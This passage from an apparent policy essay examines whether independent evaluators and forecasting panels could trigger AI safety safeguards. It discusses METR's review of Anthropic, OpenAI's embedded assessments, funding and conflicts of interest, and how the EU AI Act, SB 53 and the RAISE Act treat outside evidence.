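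The first results appeared on 5 November and concern the sort of judgement that a trigger needs. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

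The public could do little to check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers." Much of what METR saw also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. METR acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgement more than it would like.

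The wording is also a problem for a forecast-based trigger. "Plausible" is as vague as OpenAI's statement that it could not rule out Critical. A number would have revealed no more about Anthropic's models, and a panel could have used it. Suppose outside forecasters had put the chance of a crossing at 30%, or odds of 3 to 7. If METR had reported that its evidence was three times as likely if the models had crossed the threshold as if they had not, the odds would have risen to 9 to 7, or 56%. A rule set at 50% would then have required action without anyone publishing a training secret.

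The review was also slow, appearing 113 days after the date of the models it covered. The assessment inside Anthropic had taken eleven weeks. OpenAI declared Astra Critical 25 days after its first warning. To supply evidence for a trigger, evaluators will have to give quick provisional estimates and revise them later.

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It signed agreements with METR, Apollo and two other organisations: Transluce, a non-profit that studies how models behave, and Goodfire, a company that analyses their inner workings. The terms of the arrangements that the two companies and their evaluators have described vary a good deal:

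| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with access close to that of the company's own risk staff | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review of the chemical and biological chapter of one risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months, on agreed claims, models and periods | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions |
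| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and selected internal tests | OpenAI can request redactions; nothing on internal-only models |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly as an essential part of its deal with OpenAI. Those limits are considerable. OpenAI decides which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may also withhold information for security or commercial reasons, but it has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable.

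Transluce writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level'" access. It also cannot publish results about internal-only models, and this restriction matters most here because forecasters know least about those models. But Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can review the company's safety decisions. An outsider's evidence about an unreleased model could therefore reach people with the authority to act on it, even if the public never saw it.

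Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presents the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord and doesn't mention the stronger promise of 12 September. Goodfire's work seems to him closer to a contractor's, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. It is too early to conclude that OpenAI has abandoned the pledge, because these are pilots, and OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow theirs with broader access in early 2027.

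Outsiders may learn less from formal access if staff are afraid to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the company dismissed them over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. Apollo's agreement also bars it from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

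### Who pays, who chooses and who writes the questions

Anthropic argues that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Its arrangement with Accenture, a consulting firm, is hard to reconcile with that. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations, and concedes that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that the two already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

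The non-profits avoid this by refusing the money. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and desks. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September under an unpaid agreement, though Anthropic could review and edit the summary. The evaluators still depend on the companies, which can decline to invite them back.

Money should be a smaller problem for forecasting panels. Paying all 339 experts on the monthly panel $2,000 a year costs $678,000, and the 21 people who answered GovAI's questions on worms received about $15,000 in total for the first round. The researchers who write the questions and analyse the answers add to the cost, but a regulator or a charity could still pay for a panel without help from the company concerned.

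It is harder to find people with no ties to the industry. The superforecaster who writes as deneufville forecasts professionally for Good Judgment, Metaculus and the Swift Centre, has also forecast for Microsoft AI, and is now helping a start-up build AI forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute has advised leading AI companies on their safety policies, mostly in confidence. These ties don't show that anyone's forecasts are biased. Excluding everyone who has worked for a developer would rule out some of the people with the best records, but ignoring such work would give developers an easy way to win favour with future panellists. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessors cover disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, and a forecasting panel could adopt both.

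Who chooses a panel's members can matter more than who pays them. If a 20% limit had applied to the worm survey's answers, a developer that preferred not to act could have avoided doing so by inviting only superforecasters. At present the companies choose their own evaluators, and OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's staff who works on site. It may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which is reasonable for people who will handle secret models. A forecasting panel could separate selection from screening by having an outside body draw members at random from a published list and letting the developer object only on stated security grounds.

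Developers also have an advantage in wording the questions. An outsider who doesn't know what is in training can't write a precise question about it, while the developer can write one with a reassuring answer. Apollo may examine only the claims, models and periods it has agreed with OpenAI. A forecasting question about OpenAI's persuasion threshold became unanswerable when the company dropped the category. An embedded evaluator is well placed to write the questions. METR's staff could ask, for example, whether a model now in training will pass a named test by a certain date, and a panel could answer without learning anything else about the model.

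### What company policies allow

OpenAI's safety policy lets its advisory group ask independent experts for an opinion. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm the company's claims about safety or add evidence to them. The company still makes the claims and the decision. METR, an outside evaluator, notes that its ten-business-day test of Claude Opus 5.5 was not meant to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its policies.

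An outside forecast also cannot trigger safeguards unless the developer has committed to add them for the risk in question. Anterola and colleagues report that version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, dropped the cyber category, which the previous version had listed without setting a threshold. The company still tests for hacking ability, but no result commits it to add safeguards. Nor would a panel's forecast that the next Claude model would automate serious cyberattacks, however confident the panel was.

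Most policies also lack a numerical limit to compare a forecast with. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies on whether they define how much risk they will accept, in terms of probability and severity, and all scored below 25%. Policies commonly use words such as "severe" and "acceptable", which a company would have to replace with a figure before anyone could say whether a forecast exceeded it.

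OpenAI once hired expert forecasters to advise on a release. Before it launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it was concerned that the launch might speed up a race between developers and lead them to lower their safety standards. It asked the forecasters how changes to the timing, publicity and commercial terms of the launch would affect signs of such a race. According to the GPT-4 system card, they predicted that waiting another six months and publicising the model more quietly would each reduce the acceleration.

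Rather than wait, OpenAI released GPT-4 to paying ChatGPT users on 14 March 2023, opened a waiting list for developers, and demonstrated the model in a public livestream the same day. The system card also raised a doubt about the second piece of advice, because recent launches had shown that quiet publicity does little when a model offers new abilities that anybody can use. It reported the forecasts as one consideration among several, and gave neither probabilities nor a figure at which OpenAI would have delayed the release.

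The case is a fair example of what a purely advisory forecast can do. OpenAI chose the forecasters, asked a good question and published an inconvenient answer, which is more than most companies have done. But nobody can tell whether the answer was right. OpenAI launched in March, so the forecast for a September launch could not be scored, as happens in a decision market when a forecast's condition is not met. The company also did not have to explain why it rejected the advice to delay. A developer could easily promise to publish its reasons within a week if it goes ahead after a forecast passes a stated figure.

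### What the law gives outsiders

The European Union's AI Act gives outside experts the most formal role. It sets up a scientific panel to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. The Commission's rules allow up to 60 members, who serve for two years at a time and must be independent of AI providers. Under Article 90, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete and identifiable EU-wide risk, or that a model meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk.

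An alert allows the Commission to act but doesn't require it to. The Commission may demand documents from the developer. It may evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, including panel members, to do so, and it can ask for access to the source code. If the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern, the Commission may ask the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these enforcement powers.

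The scientific panel could use a forecast as part of its reasons. "Reason to suspect" is a lower standard than proof, and a well-founded estimate that a particular model gives serious help to amateurs might meet it. A forecast that some company will build such a model next year probably would not, because the panel would have no model to name. If the panel gives good grounds, the Commission may also request information from a developer on its behalf, which no forecasting platform can arrange. The panel is therefore the natural body to commission forecasts from people with less access and to judge whether secret evidence supports them.

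Under the same Act, developers can show that they comply by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which makes forecasting part of a safety framework. For risks that a company has divided into tiers by capability, it must estimate when it will develop a model beyond the highest tier its models have already reached. It may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain its assumptions. It may consider aggregate forecasts, surveys and estimates produced with other developers, but it does not have to use outside forecasts. The Code also lists expert panels and forecasts of general trends among the ways to gather information about a risk, and it requires evaluation by independent outsiders, with some exceptions.

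The Code does not require any safeguard to take effect as an estimated date approaches. The companies' estimates could still be useful, because the AI Office receives them and can later compare them with what happened. The only Metaculus forecast for OpenAI's Critical level gave a date that was months too late. If OpenAI's own estimate was two weeks late, outside forecasts would add little to it, but if it was a year late, the AI Office would have grounds to insist on a second opinion. Publishing the size of the errors would not require publishing the companies' plans.

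California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, including how they manage risks from internal use, to report how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, and to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law doesn't require a company to hire an auditor. It allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company breaks its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. The maximum fine equals about six and a half minutes of Anthropic's revenue, based on the annual figure of $81 billion reported in October.

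SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define a catastrophe as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage, according to Anterola and colleagues. The laws set the severity threshold that forecasters need, but not how probable such an event must be before a developer has to act. A company could promise in its SB 53 framework to add safeguards when an independent panel's estimate of such an event passed 1% a year. Breaking that promise would be a fairly clear violation of its own framework, so the law would enforce a forecast-based trigger that a company had adopted voluntarily.

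One government procedure already uses an estimated probability as a cut-off. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the UK's National Security Risk Assessment, which guides planning for emergencies, excludes emerging risks with a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year and those more than two years away. In the 2022 tournament, the experts' median estimate for human extinction caused by AI by 2030 works out to about 1 in 40,000 a year if spread evenly over eight years, and the superforecasters' to about 1 in 8 million. Only the experts' estimate is above the probability cut-off. However, the government makes its own assessments, and including a risk in its planning doesn't require any developer to change anything.

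None of these European, American or British rules requires a developer to add a safeguard when an outside forecast passes a set figure. The duties they impose depend on what a developer has built, observed or promised, or on an official's decision to intervene. Proposals for stricter rules mostly work the same way. For AI that speeds up AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose measuring the rate of progress, establishing its past trend, and setting the threshold at the point where a model breaks that trend. They expect independent auditors to check this, and an oversight body to enforce it if governments ever create one.
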